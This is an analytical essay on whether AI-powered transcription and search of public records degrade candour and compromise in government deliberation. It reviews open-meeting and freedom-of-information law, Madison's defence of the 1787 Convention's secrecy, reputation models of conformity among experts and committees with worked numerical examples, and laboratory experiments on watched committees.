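# Does AI-enabled transparency degrade deliberation in government?

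## What open government laws expose, and why some discussion stays private

Open government laws let the public see how public bodies work. Open-meeting laws, also called sunshine laws in the United States, require public bodies to meet where the public can watch. Freedom of information (FOI) laws let people obtain government records on request. Many legislatures, courts and central banks also publish transcripts of what their members said. This openness serves accountability because people who can see how officials reach decisions can spot abuse and vote accordingly.

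Officials who know that outsiders will hear or read their words may keep doubts to themselves, avoid unpopular options and refuse to compromise. This objection to open government goes back at least to the drafting of the US Constitution in 1787. The problem was long limited because few people would sit through a four-hour council meeting or read ten thousand pages of email. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now transcribe, search and summarise such material with very little effort. It is unclear whether government still benefits from exposure on that scale, or whether it makes officials worse at deciding things together.

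### Decisions and deliberation

Deliberation is the discussion in which officials exchange information, test arguments and bargain before they decide. Candour is saying what one believes, including doubts, dissent and unpopular options. Compromise is accepting less than one wanted in return for concessions from others. Either candour or compromise can occur without the other, since an official can state a view bluntly and never move from it, and negotiators can trade concessions while hiding what they want.

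Much of the argument depends on whether government discloses its decisions or its deliberations. Transparency of decisions means disclosing what a body decided, who voted for it and what followed, while transparency of deliberation means disclosing what people said or wrote beforehand. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had overseen regulation in the Obama White House, drew a similar distinction in *Output Transparency vs. Input Transparency* (2016). His "outputs" include regulations, findings about air and water quality, and cost-benefit analyses. "Inputs" are "who, within government, said what to whom, and when, and why". People can use outputs in their daily lives, so Sunstein wanted government to publish far more of them without waiting for requests. He urged caution about inputs because disclosing them can do little good and much harm.

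Inputs and outputs are not always easy to separate. A Cato Institute commentary on Sunstein's draft pointed out that data an agency collects is an output, but becomes an input once the agency uses it to decide how to regulate. This is a fair point about data and analysis, but it has less force for the material at issue here, the words of officials in meetings, memos and emails, which are clearly inputs.

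### What the main laws require and exempt

Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) in 1966. Under the U.S. Code, "any person" who reasonably describes a record may request it from a federal agency, which has 20 working days to decide whether to comply. If only part of a document is exempt, the agency must release the rest. A requester can challenge a refusal in court, where the judge reviews the decision afresh and the agency must justify withholding the record. The law applies to executive departments and independent regulators, but not to Congress or the courts, because the definition of "agency" in the U.S. Code's *Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) excludes both.

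FOIA also separates decisions from deliberation. An agency with more than one member must keep a public record of each member's final votes, but Exemption 5 lets agencies withhold internal memorandums and letters that an opponent could not obtain from them in a lawsuit. The main protection under Exemption 5 is the deliberative process privilege. It is the best-known example of a deliberative exemption, a rule that lets government withhold internal advice and discussion from FOI requests. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Deliberative Process Privilege* lists the usual justifications, among them encouraging frank discussion of policy and avoiding the release of proposals before they are adopted.

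The Supreme Court clarified the scope of the privilege in a 2021 case, which the Justice Department's *The Supreme Court's Exemption 5 Ruling* describes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed a rule on industrial cooling-water intakes, which can trap and kill aquatic animals. In 2013 staff at two wildlife agencies drafted opinions concluding that the rule would jeopardize protected species. Their superiors never approved the drafts or sent them to the EPA. Consultations continued, the EPA revised the rule, and the final opinion found no jeopardy. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, requested the drafts, arguing that they were final in effect because they had led the EPA to change course. The Court ruled seven to two that the agencies could withhold them. The test was whether a document "communicates a policy on which the agency has settled", and influence on events did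 not make it final. Withholding such documents makes it harder for outsiders to learn why a policy changed.

Agencies use Exemption 5 heavily. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 81,752 citations in fiscal year 2013, the peak, and generally between 60,000 and 70,000 a year since. Congress tightened the rules for withholding records in 2016. The deliberative process privilege no longer covers records 25 years old or more, and an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects.

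The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 applies to meetings rather than records. It covers federal agencies headed by a group of members, most of whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. According to *Government in the Sunshine Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), there are about 50 such agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Communications Commission. The public may watch their meetings but has no right to speak. EPIC's *Text of the Government in the Sunshine Act* defines a "meeting" as deliberations among at least as many members as the agency needs to take action. If a five-member commission needs three members to act, two can deliberate in private but three cannot.

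The Act has ten exemptions, and most of them mirror FOIA's. None corresponds to FOIA's Exemption 5, which protects written deliberation. ACUS explains that Congress wanted deliberation among the heads of these agencies to be as public as possible. In 1989 a federal court, ruling on a comparable exemption for advisory committees, refused to let a commission close a meeting just to make candid discussion easier. Under the two laws, Exemption 5 usually protects doubts that a commissioner puts in a memo to colleagues, but if the commissioner voices the same doubts to a quorum, the meeting is supposed to be open.

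An agency can close a meeting only if a majority of its members vote on the record to do so. It must also publish an explanation and, in most cases, keep a full transcript or recording for at least two years. But the courts have held that members may gather privately to receive information, and may vote by circulating papers without meeting. The penalties for breaking the Act are mild, and no court has ever reversed an agency's action because of a violation.

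The Senate passed its version by 94 votes to 0, and the House passed the bill by 390 to 5. Votes like these lead some people to suspect that disclosure is hard to reduce once increased, and so grows beyond what is useful. This claim is known as the transparency ratchet. An essay in the magazine The American Interest complains that reform groups treat criticism of any one transparency rule as opposition to transparency in general.

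All fifty US states have their own open-meeting laws. An appendix to *Government in the Sunshine Act* (1975), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the federal bill, summarised them. The state laws cover city councils, school boards and other local bodies that the federal Act does not. They differ in how many members must be present for a gathering to count as a meeting and in which subjects members may discuss in private.

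Britain protects deliberation more explicitly, in two sections of the *Freedom of Information Act 2000*. Section 35 covers information that government departments hold about making policy, along with communications between ministers. It applies to the whole category, so a department need not show that release would do damage. Section 36 covers other information that departments hold, as well as information held by other public authorities, according to the *Freedom of Information Act 2000 Explanatory Notes*. For section 36 to apply, a "qualified person", often a minister or the head of the body, must reasonably believe that disclosure would be likely to inhibit frank advice or "the free and frank exchange of views for the purposes of deliberation", statutory wording quoted on the *Section 36* page of the ICO, the UK's information regulator.

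Both British exemptions normally give way if the public interest in disclosure is at least as strong as the interest in secrecy. In *Garrard v ICO* (2025), a tribunal accepted that section 36 exists to protect frank advice but still held that the exemption did not apply, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW. American law has no such balancing test for Exemption 5, only the requirement of foreseeable harm.

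### The arguments for openness and for secrecy

Even critics of transparency grant that democracy needs some of it. Voters cannot hold officials to account without knowing what they did, and, according to the essay in The American Interest, rival parties and branches of government need the information to check one another. Officials may also prepare better and work harder when they expect an audience (the discipline effect), and lobbyists have a harder time capturing a process that outsiders can see.

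Transparency about decisions is enough for most of this, but some abuses show up only in the discussions beforehand. In 2014, federal officials restricted more than 37 square miles of airspace around Ferguson, Missouri, during protests there. The restriction had to be public so that pilots would know about it. Recorded telephone calls, cited in the Cato Institute commentary, showed that local officials had sought the restriction to keep news helicopters away.

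The best-known argument for secrecy comes from the convention that wrote the US Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787. Its rules, reproduced in Teaching American History's *The Rules of the Convention*, forbade members to print, publish or pass on anything said in the room without the Convention's permission. The delegates also refused, without dissent, to record how individual members voted. Rufus King of Massachusetts had argued that opinions would change often and fill the minutes with contradictions. George Mason of Virginia added that a written record would make it harder for members to change their minds "on conviction" and would give ammunition to opponents of the result.

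James Madison, the Virginia delegate who took the fullest notes of the debates, defended the secrecy rule while it was in force. In *Letter from James Madison to James Monroe*, he called it prudent because it would secure "the requisite freedom of discussion" and prevent a mass of false reports. The historian Jared Sparks recorded a fuller version in his *Journal* after visiting him in 1830. In that account, members who had committed themselves in public would have felt bound to stay consistent, whereas in secret "no man felt himself obliged to retain his opinions" once he had stopped believing them. Madison thought that no constitution would have come out of a public convention. Thomas Jefferson, who was in Europe at the time, called the rule "so abominable a precedent" and blamed it on ignorance of the value of public discussion.

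Madison's fear of how opponents might use the record was well founded. Farrand (1911), in *Farrand on the Federal Convention of 1787*, reports that Edmond Genet, a former French minister to the United States, published extracts from another delegate's notes in 1808, when Madison was running for president. Genet pieced the quotations together so that Madison seemed to have worked to destroy the state governments.

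In a review for the Independent Institute, the philosopher Jimmy Licon summarises the modern version of the argument, from Brian Kogelmann's book *Secret Government* (2021), as saying that citizens dislike politicians who change position, so a politician whose every move is visible has a reason not to change. Being watched could affect officials in several ways. Posturing is taking a position to impress an audience instead of to reach agreement. The conformity effect is the tendency of watched officials to avoid dissent and say what others expect. The chilling effect is saying or writing less because it may come out. A Vox article excerpted in The Living Library's *Against transparency* gives everyday examples of what people might stop saying, such as half-baked ideas in a brainstorm or a blunt view of a colleague's weaknesses.

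The Convention is limited evidence for the value of secrecy. Madison had helped write the document whose success he was explaining, and the strongest version of his claim is a recollection from 43 years later. Mason's objection and the letter to Monroe are better evidence, because they show what delegates expected at the time. Still, there was no public convention to compare it with. Secrecy also doesn't guarantee a deal. Brookings (2016) points to the "Super Committee" of 2011, six Republicans and six Democrats in Congress who were told to cut the deficit by $1.5 trillion. They worked almost entirely in secret and could not get a majority for any plan.

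Researchers who want firmer answers look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control, such as a new law or court ruling, that exposes some officials to scrutiny but not others. If the reason for the event has nothing to do with how those officials were behaving, comparing the two groups comes close to a real experiment. A common method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unexposed group from the change in the exposed group over the same period. Suppose dissents fall from 10 to 6 a year on a committee that starts publishing transcripts, and from 9 to 8 on a similar committee that does not. The estimated effect is (6 − 10) − (8 − 9) = −3, or three fewer dissents a year. The method assumes that dissents on both committees would have changed by the same amount if neither had published transcripts, and much of the dispute over any such study is about that assumption.

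### Four ways in which regimes differ

If both arguments have merit, the useful question is how much and what kind of exposure is best. *The Transparency Tax* (2018), by the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods, starts from the premise that beyond some point, more transparency has drawbacks. That point probably depends on four features of a regime.

Transparency rules differ in what they make public, whether a vote, a memo or every word of a discussion, and in who can see it. Only members could read the journal of the 1787 Convention, while anyone can request records under FOIA. According to The American Interest, most requesters are people seeking their own files or businesses seeking information about competitors.

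The delay before government discussions become public varies widely. The public can watch a Sunshine Act meeting as it happens, the Federal Reserve releases transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, and readers waited until 1819 for the Constitutional Convention's journal and until 1840 for Madison's notes. Actual delays also differ from official ones. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (2026), Adam Marshall, a lawyer who litigates FOIA cases for journalists, reports that federal agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request.

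The last feature is how easily people can search public records. Lawyers say a record has practical obscurity when anyone may read it but finding it or getting through it takes too much effort. No statute promised officials this protection, but it covered the recordings of most council meetings ever held.

AI mainly reduces delay and the effort of searching. AI monitoring of officials means using AI to record, transcribe, search, score or draw inferences from what officials say, write and do, and several governments already use such tools. Agencies are also trying AI to answer records requests, and Marshall thinks it could one day handle a whole FOIA request, from finding the records to redacting them. The Vox article, written in 2016, considered recording public servants everywhere and opening the recordings to all, because digital storage had become cheap. At that time, somebody would still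 have had to listen to the recordings. Now a resident can ask AI about ten years of council meetings without attending one, even if the open-meeting law that governs the council has not changed.

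## Models of how being watched changes what officials say

In its 1974 ruling on the Watergate tapes, the US Supreme Court cited "human experience" in remarking that "those who expect public dissemination of their remarks may well temper candor". Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, quotes the line and asks when ordinary self-interest would lead to such behaviour. He is one of several economists who write down what an official wants and what outsiders can see, then calculate what the official will say. The numbers in these models are invented, but the models are useful for showing which facts about officials and their audience make exposure helpful or harmful.

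Most of the models assume that officials have career concerns, meaning they want others to think they are capable because reappointment or a better job depends on it. According to Fehrler and Hughes in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, the economist Bengt Holmström, who introduced the idea, found that career concerns make people work harder the more their employer sees. Gersbach and Hahn's *Information Acquisition and Transparency in Committees* extends this discipline effect to committees whose members can put effort into becoming better informed. In the model, members of an open committee make more effort and so reach the right decision more often. They are also generally worse off, so officials can dislike openness even if they have nothing to hide.

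The discipline effect has a limit even in theory. As Prat notes, Holmström also found that people have less reason to work hard once their employer has a precise idea of how able they are. An official with twenty years of searchable speeches may therefore have little reason to work hard to demonstrate ability.

### A worked example

Prat's question is different. Suppose officials have already done the work; will they report what they found?

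Suppose a council asks an expert whether school enrollment will hold up (state A) or fall (state B). Everyone knows beforehand that A has a 70% chance and B 30%. Half of all experts are able and read the evidence correctly 95% of the time. The other half read it correctly 60% of the time, and no expert knows which kind they are. The council follows the expert's advice. The expert cares only about reputation, which is the probability observers assign to the expert being able. It starts at 0.5.

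Suppose first that all experts report what they see. An able expert then reports A with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, and a less able one with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Observers who hear only "A" therefore put the chance that the expert is able at 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.54) = 0.557. If they hear "B", they put it at 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.46) = 0.410. Reporting A makes an expert look more able because A is usually true and able experts usually see that it is.

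Now take an expert who has seen signs of B. Given the prior odds and the average accuracy of 77.5%, B is true with a probability of about 0.60, so the council would be better off hearing "B". But saying "B" would lower the expert's reputation by 0.147, so the expert says "A", as does every other expert in that position. The council always hears "A" and is right 70% of the time instead of 77.5%.

Observers who realize this will learn nothing from "A", and the reputation of anyone who says it will return to 0.5. Experts still won't be honest, because an expert who said "B" would be admitting to having seen signs of B, and their reputation would drop to 0.410.

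The result changes if observers wait for the enrolment figures before judging the experts. An expert who turns out to be right then has a reputation of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.6) = 0.613, and one who turns out to be wrong has 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.4) = 0.111. The expert who saw signs of B can expect a reputation of 0.596 × 0.613 + 0.404 × 0.111 = 0.410 from honesty. Saying "A" swaps the two probabilities and yields 0.314. The expert therefore does better by being honest, and the council is right 77.5% of the time. The council also learns something about its experts, which it could not do when they all said the same thing.

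In intermediate cases, observers have some chance of knowing the outcome when they form their opinion. The table shows what an expert who saw signs of B can then expect.

| Chance that observers know the outcome | Expected reputation from saying B | Expected reputation from saying A | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.410 | 0.557 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.436 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 0.410 | 0.362 | 77.5% |
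| 1 | 0.410 | 0.314 | 77.5% |

The official switches from pretending to honesty when the chance that observers learn the outcome reaches about 0.60. As Prat writes, "conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure." An honest official gets 0.410 in every row because learning the outcome does not change, on average, what observers should think of someone who saw signs of B. Learning the outcome only takes away the gain from pretending.

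### Instant judgement and delayed release

The same threshold applies to an official whom people judge twice, once on the day and again when the results are in. Unless at least about 60% of what the official has at stake depends on the later judgement, the official does better by conforming. Few people used to form a view of a council meeting on the day it happened. If AI can send every voter and future employer a summary of who said what that evening, the early judgement will matter more, even though nobody yet knows who was right.

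Delaying the release of a record removes the early judgement if the results are known by the time the record comes out. Prat gives the example of a health reform, whose provisions the public can see at once but whose effects take years to develop. A five-year delay, like the Federal Reserve's for its transcripts, is probably long enough to see the effects of an interest-rate decision, but may be too short for a railway. Delay also weakens the discipline effect, because an official who expects to retire before the release date has less reason to prepare.

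Prat goes further and advises that an action, or even the intention to take it, should stay hidden until people can observe its consequences. As partial support, he notes that all of the thirty-odd countries with open government codes at the time allowed some secrecy while a decision was in progress. In Sweden, whose law is the oldest, citizens had no right to information about a decision until the government had implemented it. George Mason similarly called the secrecy of the 1787 Convention "a proper precaution" because the finished business might look quite different from its first drafts.

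This advice is too demanding as a general rule for a democracy. Elections often come before the consequences of a decision are known, so voters who could not see how their representative voted until then would sometimes have no voting record to judge. The argument is much more persuasive for what officials say before a decision, because voters lose less by waiting to see it.

### When knowing the outcome is not enough

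In the school example, the harm comes entirely from judging the experts before the outcome is known, because they are equally good at recognising A and B. When that is true and their evidence is worth following, experts always do best by being honest if observers judge them knowing the outcome. Prat's more surprising result concerns experts whose ability shows up in only one of the two states.

His numerical example can be put in terms of flood forecasting. Floods come in half of all years. Able forecasters always recognise a flood year, but in other years they only guess. Less able forecasters guess every year, and half of all forecasters are able. If everyone reported honestly and observers saw both the forecast and the weather, a forecaster who predicted a flood would have a reputation of 2/3 if it came and 1/2 if it didn't. One who predicted no flood would have a reputation of zero if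 a flood came, because no able forecaster would have missed it, and 1/2 if it stayed dry. Predicting a flood is never worse for a forecaster's reputation and sometimes better, so everybody predicts a flood every year and is right half the time.

Forecasts would be more accurate if observers learned only whether each forecast was right, and not what it was. Forecasters would then try to be right, so they would report honestly and succeed five times in eight.

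It is hard to imagine a government hiding its forecasts while publishing how accurate they were. Investment funds come closer to that arrangement. Prat cites a study that compared American pension funds, whose investors talk to the managers about strategy, with mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at yearly returns. The more closely watched pension funds did worse, which fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

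Prat also points out that employers do best to promise not to look in exactly the cases where looking afterwards would tell them most. Such a promise is hard to keep when a complete recording exists.

Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that letting observers learn the outcome can even increase the expected damage when one kind of mistake does more damage than the other. Suppose that closing a school the council turns out to need does twice as much damage as keeping a half-empty one open. If observers judge only the report, every expert says "A", no school closes, and the expected damage is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. If observers wait for the outcome, experts follow their evidence and the expected damage is 0.7 × 0.225 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.225 × 1 = 0.38. The experts are right more often, but they make more of the more damaging mistakes because their reputations depend on being right, not on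 the size of the damage.

### Committees

Unlike with a lone expert, outsiders nearly always know what a committee decided, so secrecy hides only who argued and voted for what. *Decision making in committees* (Levy 2007) models members who care about their individual reputations. When votes are secret, outsiders have to judge every member by the group's decision, and Levy finds that members then follow whatever bias the committee already had. If a reform needs a supermajority, members vote against it more often than they otherwise would, which makes a conservative rule even more conservative. *Is Transparency to no avail?* (Swank and Visser 2007) explains that the conventional decision acts as a safe haven because it obscures how members voted.

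In Levy's model, secrecy produces this conformity. When individual votes are public, it disappears and the committee accepts more reforms. But she also concludes that a secret committee with the right voting rule may decide better than an open one.

Levy's results concern votes. Discussion adds another problem, because officials who disagree in public reveal that at least one of them is wrong. Visser and Swank (2007) model this in *On Committees of Experts*. Two members must approve or reject a project that is worth doing only if both have favourable evidence. A competent member reads the evidence perfectly, while an incompetent one guesses.

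If each member has an even chance of being competent, outsiders who know what both members found will put each one's chance of competence at 0.6 when they agree and 0.33 when they disagree. Both members, including the one who lost the argument, therefore gain by claiming afterwards that they agreed all along. Frederick Schultz, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, recommended this: "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public."

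The united front can also distort the decision. Approval takes two favourable opinions, so when outsiders see only the decision, approval is worth 0.6 to each member's reputation. Rejection is worth only 0.45 because it may hide a split. If members care enough about that gap, they will sometimes approve a project when their evidence conflicts. They cannot always do so, because approval would then no longer signal agreement. Requiring unanimity limits the damage by giving a veto to the member who cares least about reputation. If members can mislead each other, the one who cares most about reputation will exaggerate the project's merits to win the other over.

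Visser and Swank illustrate this with the Kennedy administration's plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. Several advisers had serious doubts but did not press them. Arthur Schlesinger, one of the White House staff, later said he had held back because objecting might look presumptuous in a college professor. The planning was secret, but secrecy did not produce candour because the audience that mattered to Schlesinger was in the room. *Committees As Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2018) returns to this point with a model in which colleagues judge a member by the discussion, while outsiders judge by the group's decision. Concern for what colleagues think gives members a strong reason to prepare, so a closed committee keeps some of the discipline effect.

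Swank and Visser find that a committee makes the best possible decision when outsiders can watch the whole discussion. They assume that nobody will know for years whether the decision was right, so outsiders judge members by how well their statements agree. A member who expects the others to be honest has the best chance of matching them by being honest too. This works partly because the two states of the world are equally likely in their model, so members have no obvious answer to fall back on. In the school example, too, the temptation to say "A" would vanish if A and B were equally likely. The result also assumes that members don't know how competent they are. When they do know, an open discussion can lead to posturing.

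Openness then gives members a reason to agree on a position privately and present it together, since public disagreement hurts everyone's reputation. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, predicted this when Congress pressed the committee that sets interest rates to be more open. He expected one-on-one discussions beforehand and "public meetings merely announcing already agreed-upon positions". Researchers later checked this prediction against transcripts. The US open-meeting law allows such talks as long as they involve fewer members than a quorum.

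Pre-meetings are worse than ordinary closed meetings in one respect. They have no minutes or voting rule, so seniority, prestige and rhetoric may settle the matter. But members must still support the deal in public, and one who thinks it bad enough can refuse. Swank and Visser therefore think the open meeting may still do some good by ruling out the worst deals. Better recording of the official meeting doesn't change how pre-meetings work unless it also covers informal conversations, such as those over lunch.

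Fehrler and Hughes separate votes from discussion most clearly. In their model, members pool what they know and vote on the combined evidence if the public sees only the decision, or only the decision and the votes. If the public also sees the discussion, each member votes for the position they started with. Less able members do so even when they believe they were wrong, because switching would reveal that they are less able. This gives a reason for Mason's worry about members changing their minds "on conviction". It also supports distinguishing transparency of decisions from transparency of deliberation, since only publishing the discussion does harm in this model.

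### Bargaining before an audience

Officials may also want to look loyal, because voters often suspect that a representative shares someone else's interests and can see a compromise as proof. The political scientist David Stasavage modelled this in papers published in 2004 and 2007. Swank and Visser summarise the 2007 paper as showing that delegates have more reason to use their votes to signal loyalty in open proceedings than in closed ones.

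A simple example shows how strongly being watched can tempt a loyal negotiator to reject a good deal. Suppose voters think a negotiator is equally likely to be loyal to them or to the other side. Half of all proposed compromises are good for the voters, but only the negotiators can tell which. A loyal negotiator accepts only the good ones, and a disloyal negotiator accepts everything. Voters who see an acceptance should put the chance of loyalty at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or one in three, while voters who see a rejection can be certain of loyalty. Accepting a good deal therefore damages a loyal negotiator's reputation, and one who cares enough about staying in office will reject it. Negotiating in private solves this problem by hiding who accepted what, but it also protects disloyal negotiators who accept bad deals.

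Swank and Visser describe two related models that reach similar conclusions for other reasons. In Fingleton and Raith's model, negotiators want to show that they can find out how far the other side will go, and open talks make them too aggressive. In Perry and Samuelson's, constituents who watch open negotiations can step in when they dislike the direction, but they may do better if they cannot interfere.

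Prat's experts conform because they fear looking wrong, and observers can correct that impression once they know the outcome. Stasavage's negotiators posture because they fear looking disloyal, which a good outcome may not fix, since a voter who wanted no compromise at all will not forgive one because it worked. Delaying disclosure therefore does less to change the final verdict on negotiators, though it still helps them during the talks by letting them finish before anyone objects.

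### Reasons that outsiders can follow

In all these models, outsiders understand what they hear. The philosopher Onora O'Neill briefly criticized transparency in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, and Nguyen quotes and develops her criticism in *Transparency is Surveillance*. O'Neill thought that people who know that everything they say or write will become public "may massage the truth". On her account, employers write bland references and head teachers write bland reports, so transparency, which is supposed to support trust, gives people less to trust.

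The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks the damage can go deeper. He argues that public transparency makes experts justify their actions to non-experts. Non-experts cannot follow many of an expert's real reasons, either because assessing them takes training or because the expert cannot put them into words. A paediatrician, for example, may see at a glance that a baby is ill without being able to give a rule for it. In his view, experts therefore come under pressure to find reasons that outsiders can follow, which distorts what they say and do.

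How much transparency distorts what experts do depends on how closely outsiders can check their reasons. Under loose oversight, experts act as before and invent a reason for the paperwork, as O'Neill describes. When outsiders can check the reasons independently, experts stop doing things they cannot publicly justify. In the most extreme case, they come to think in the same terms they use to justify themselves to the public. Nguyen illustrates this with an example from the historian Theodore Porter. For more than a century, the US Army Corps of Engineers weighed many kinds of considerations when planning its works. It adopted cost-benefit analysis only after members of Congress repeatedly accused it of favouring some districts over others, and its engineers eventually came to use the analysis as their main guide.

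Nguyen considers scrutiny of deliberation more intrusive than scrutiny of outputs because it reaches the reasoning. But he doubts that publishing results is a safe alternative. The US State Department, for example, rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by counting convictions. Reducing poverty reduces trafficking, which leaves fewer people to convict, so a country that succeeded this way looked like a failure. This is a serious difficulty for Prat's advice to judge experts by consequences. That advice works when outsiders can recognise a good consequence, as they can with a bridge that stays up, but they have no such test for much of what governments do.

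A good reply is that most of this does not apply to politicians. Nguyen says he is mainly concerned with scientists, doctors and other specialists, and that political philosophers usually see elected officials as stand-ins for the public who do work that is not especially technical. If voters would reject a councillor's real reason for a vote, they should hear it. A duty to give public reasons may even improve the decision by ruling out reasons that nobody would defend aloud. Fehrler and Hughes note that theorists of deliberative democracy such as Jürgen Habermas and Joshua Cohen consider public deliberation essential to legitimate decision-making. Jeremy Bentham, writing about how to frame laws for people in power, held that "suspicion cannot possibly be carried to too high a pitch".

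The reply is convincing about motives, since nobody needed expertise to understand why officials in Ferguson wanted the news helicopters gone. It is weaker for the staff who advise politicians, such as the wildlife biologists whose unapproved drafts the Sierra Club wanted to read, and it does not cover everything politicians do. Nguyen imagines a politician who knows that an easy-looking solution will fail because two neighbourhoods have a history of hostility. That is a good reason, but a sensible person might not want to give it in public.

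Nguyen would prefer that fellow experts do more of the watching, but he admits that the public must then trust them. He also argues that public oversight is weak because the public lacks both expertise and time. AI clearly helps with time, since it can read everything. It is less clear whether AI helps people understand experts' reasons or only lets them misjudge more of them. AI also strengthens his point that a recording puts pressure on people even if nobody watches it, because someone could. That pressure was small when checking a recording meant going through hours of tape.

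### Which assumptions decide the answer

The models differ on whether being watched improves or degrades deliberation because their assumptions about officials differ.

The experts in Prat's model care only about reputation. Suppose that the school expert also values a correct decision, at some amount w, on a scale where a rise in reputation from 0 to 1 is worth 1. Saying "B" when the signs point to B raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.192 but lowers the expert's reputation by 0.147. The expert will be honest, even under instant judgement, if w is more than about 0.77. So conformity is a danger among people who care a good deal more about their reputation than about making the correct decision. That may describe someone hoping for reappointment next month better than a long-serving civil servant with a secure job.

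Effort matters too. Fehrler and Hughes point out that the models of Prat, Levy, and Fox and Van Weelden omit it, so the discipline effect cannot appear in them. Including effort does not help if everyone conforms, because an expert who will say "A" regardless has no use for better evidence. If only some conform, greater effort by the rest could offset the loss. If half of the experts conform under exposure, the other half would have to raise their accuracy from 77.5% to 85% for the council to do as well as it would unobserved. If a quarter conform, the others would have to reach 80%. Those improvements are large but not absurd, and a model alone cannot establish whether being watched produces them.

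Officials also have biases, which exposure may restrain. In *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, Mattozzi and Nakaguma study members who differ in competence and bias. Public voting reduces the bias of competent members, while secret voting reduces the bias of incompetent ones. Public voting leads to better decisions when the biases are large. It makes sense that a body suspected of corruption needs watching more than one whose members mostly want the right answer.

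Even if we knew all these quantities perfectly, a model of reputation could not settle how many good decisions are worth losing to prevent a bad one, because that is a question of value. Bruno (2017) observes in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* that people who demand maximum disclosure accept the loss of some good decisions in order to prevent some bad ones.

The models also omit some of what worries officials most. They assume that observers know the odds and draw the right conclusion from what they hear. Edmond Genet, who stitched together quotations to use against Madison, was not that sort of observer. Officials in the models can only choose between "A" and "B". They cannot joke, share a half-formed idea or decide to say nothing, so we can learn little from the models about the chilling effect. People may also not behave as the equations require. In a laboratory test of the united-front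 theory, *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* (Renes and Visser, 2025) found that committees that cared about their reputations distorted their decisions no more than committees that did not.

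## Experiments on watched committees, negotiators and legislators

Economists' models of reputation depend on how able committee members are and what each of them privately thinks. Outsiders rarely know these things about a real committee, so real meetings are a poor place to test the models. Experimenters can assign ability and opinions themselves by giving one volunteer good information and another bad, then decide who watches and count the mistakes. Other researchers have changed how visible real legislators and factory workers were, which gives them less control but lets them study people with real jobs to lose.

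### Committees in the laboratory

According to the theory in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, publishing votes does no harm as long as the discussion stays private. Fehrler and Hughes tested this in 2013 on 132 students in Zurich, who played 20 rounds in groups of three. In each group, two members voted and the third observed. The voters had to work out whether a jar was blue or red, which were equally likely. Each voter had a one-in-four chance of being well informed and seeing a ball of the jar's true colour. The others saw a ball that matched the jar's colour only 55% of the time. The voters announced a colour in a straw poll, chatted by computer for 90 seconds and then voted. The group's decision was red only if both voted for it, and otherwise blue.

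The observer then estimated how likely it was that each voter was well informed, and earned more for a more accurate estimate. Each voter earned money in proportion to the observer's estimate for them and nothing for a correct decision, so their only incentive was their reputation, as with Prat's experts. Depending on the session, the observer saw only the group's decision, the decision and the individual votes, or the votes together with the straw poll and the live chat.

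| What the observer saw | Wrong when the jar was red | Wrong when the jar was blue | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 25.8% | 28.3% | 27.0% |
| Decision and votes | 46.1% | 15.5% | 30.8% |
| Votes and discussion | 50.7% | 15.8% | 33.3% |

Exposure made the committees much more likely to stay with blue, the default. The overall difference of six points between the first and last rows could easily be chance, since each figure has a standard error of about three points. The differences for each colour are larger and more reliable. The watched committees were much worse at making needed changes and somewhat better at avoiding unneeded ones. In Levy's model, secret votes instead favour the status quo, but members cannot talk before they vote.

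In the chats of secret committees, 92% of voters told their partner how good their information was, and almost none of them lied. When the observer could read the chat, only half said anything about this. Four-fifths of those claimed to be well informed, and about half of those claims were false. Voters with poor information also became less willing to defer. In secret, they always gave way to a partner who claimed to know better and reported the other colour, but when the observer could read the chat, they gave way less than half the time. When one voter knew that the jar was red and the other had drawn a blue ball, secret committees never chose wrongly, while fully exposed committees chose wrongly 45% of the time.

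This was still better than the theory's prediction that no exposed voter would ever defer. Some volunteers may dislike lying. Changing one's mind also cost a voter only about 0.65 Swiss francs on average when the partner claimed to be well informed, because observers punished it less than they should have.

The middle row of the table matters most for the design of disclosure rules. Its error rates were close to those under full exposure, although the theory predicted that they would match the first row. Well-informed voters caused many of the errors, because 19% of them lied about their colour in the private straw poll and another 5% kept quiet. Observers who saw only the decision lowered their estimates of both voters by about 48 points out of 100 when it was wrong. Observers who saw the votes judged each voter separately and gave little weight to whether the group had been right. Well-informed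 voters could therefore let a partner go wrong without lowering the observers' estimate of them, and some apparently hoped to stand out by doing so.

This is a problem for the common proposal to publish votes but keep discussions private, because privacy doesn't produce candour among people competing for individual credit. But the experiment probably overstates the problem for real committees. The experimenters reshuffled the groups every round so that nobody could return a favour or a betrayal, whereas members of a council or regulatory commission may work together for years. Most officials presumably also care somewhat about the decision itself.

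Officials may also have private interests in the outcome. Mattozzi and Nakaguma built this into an experiment with 216 undergraduates in Bologna, who voted in groups of three on whether their group's colour was blue or yellow. In each round, each member had an even chance of learning the answer and otherwise received no information, and members could abstain. Everyone earned 10 points if the group chose correctly. Each member also had a randomly assigned favoured colour and earned a bonus if the group chose it, 14 points in some sessions and 1 in others. Members earned a further 9 points for personally voting correctly under "public" voting, and 1 point under "secret" voting.

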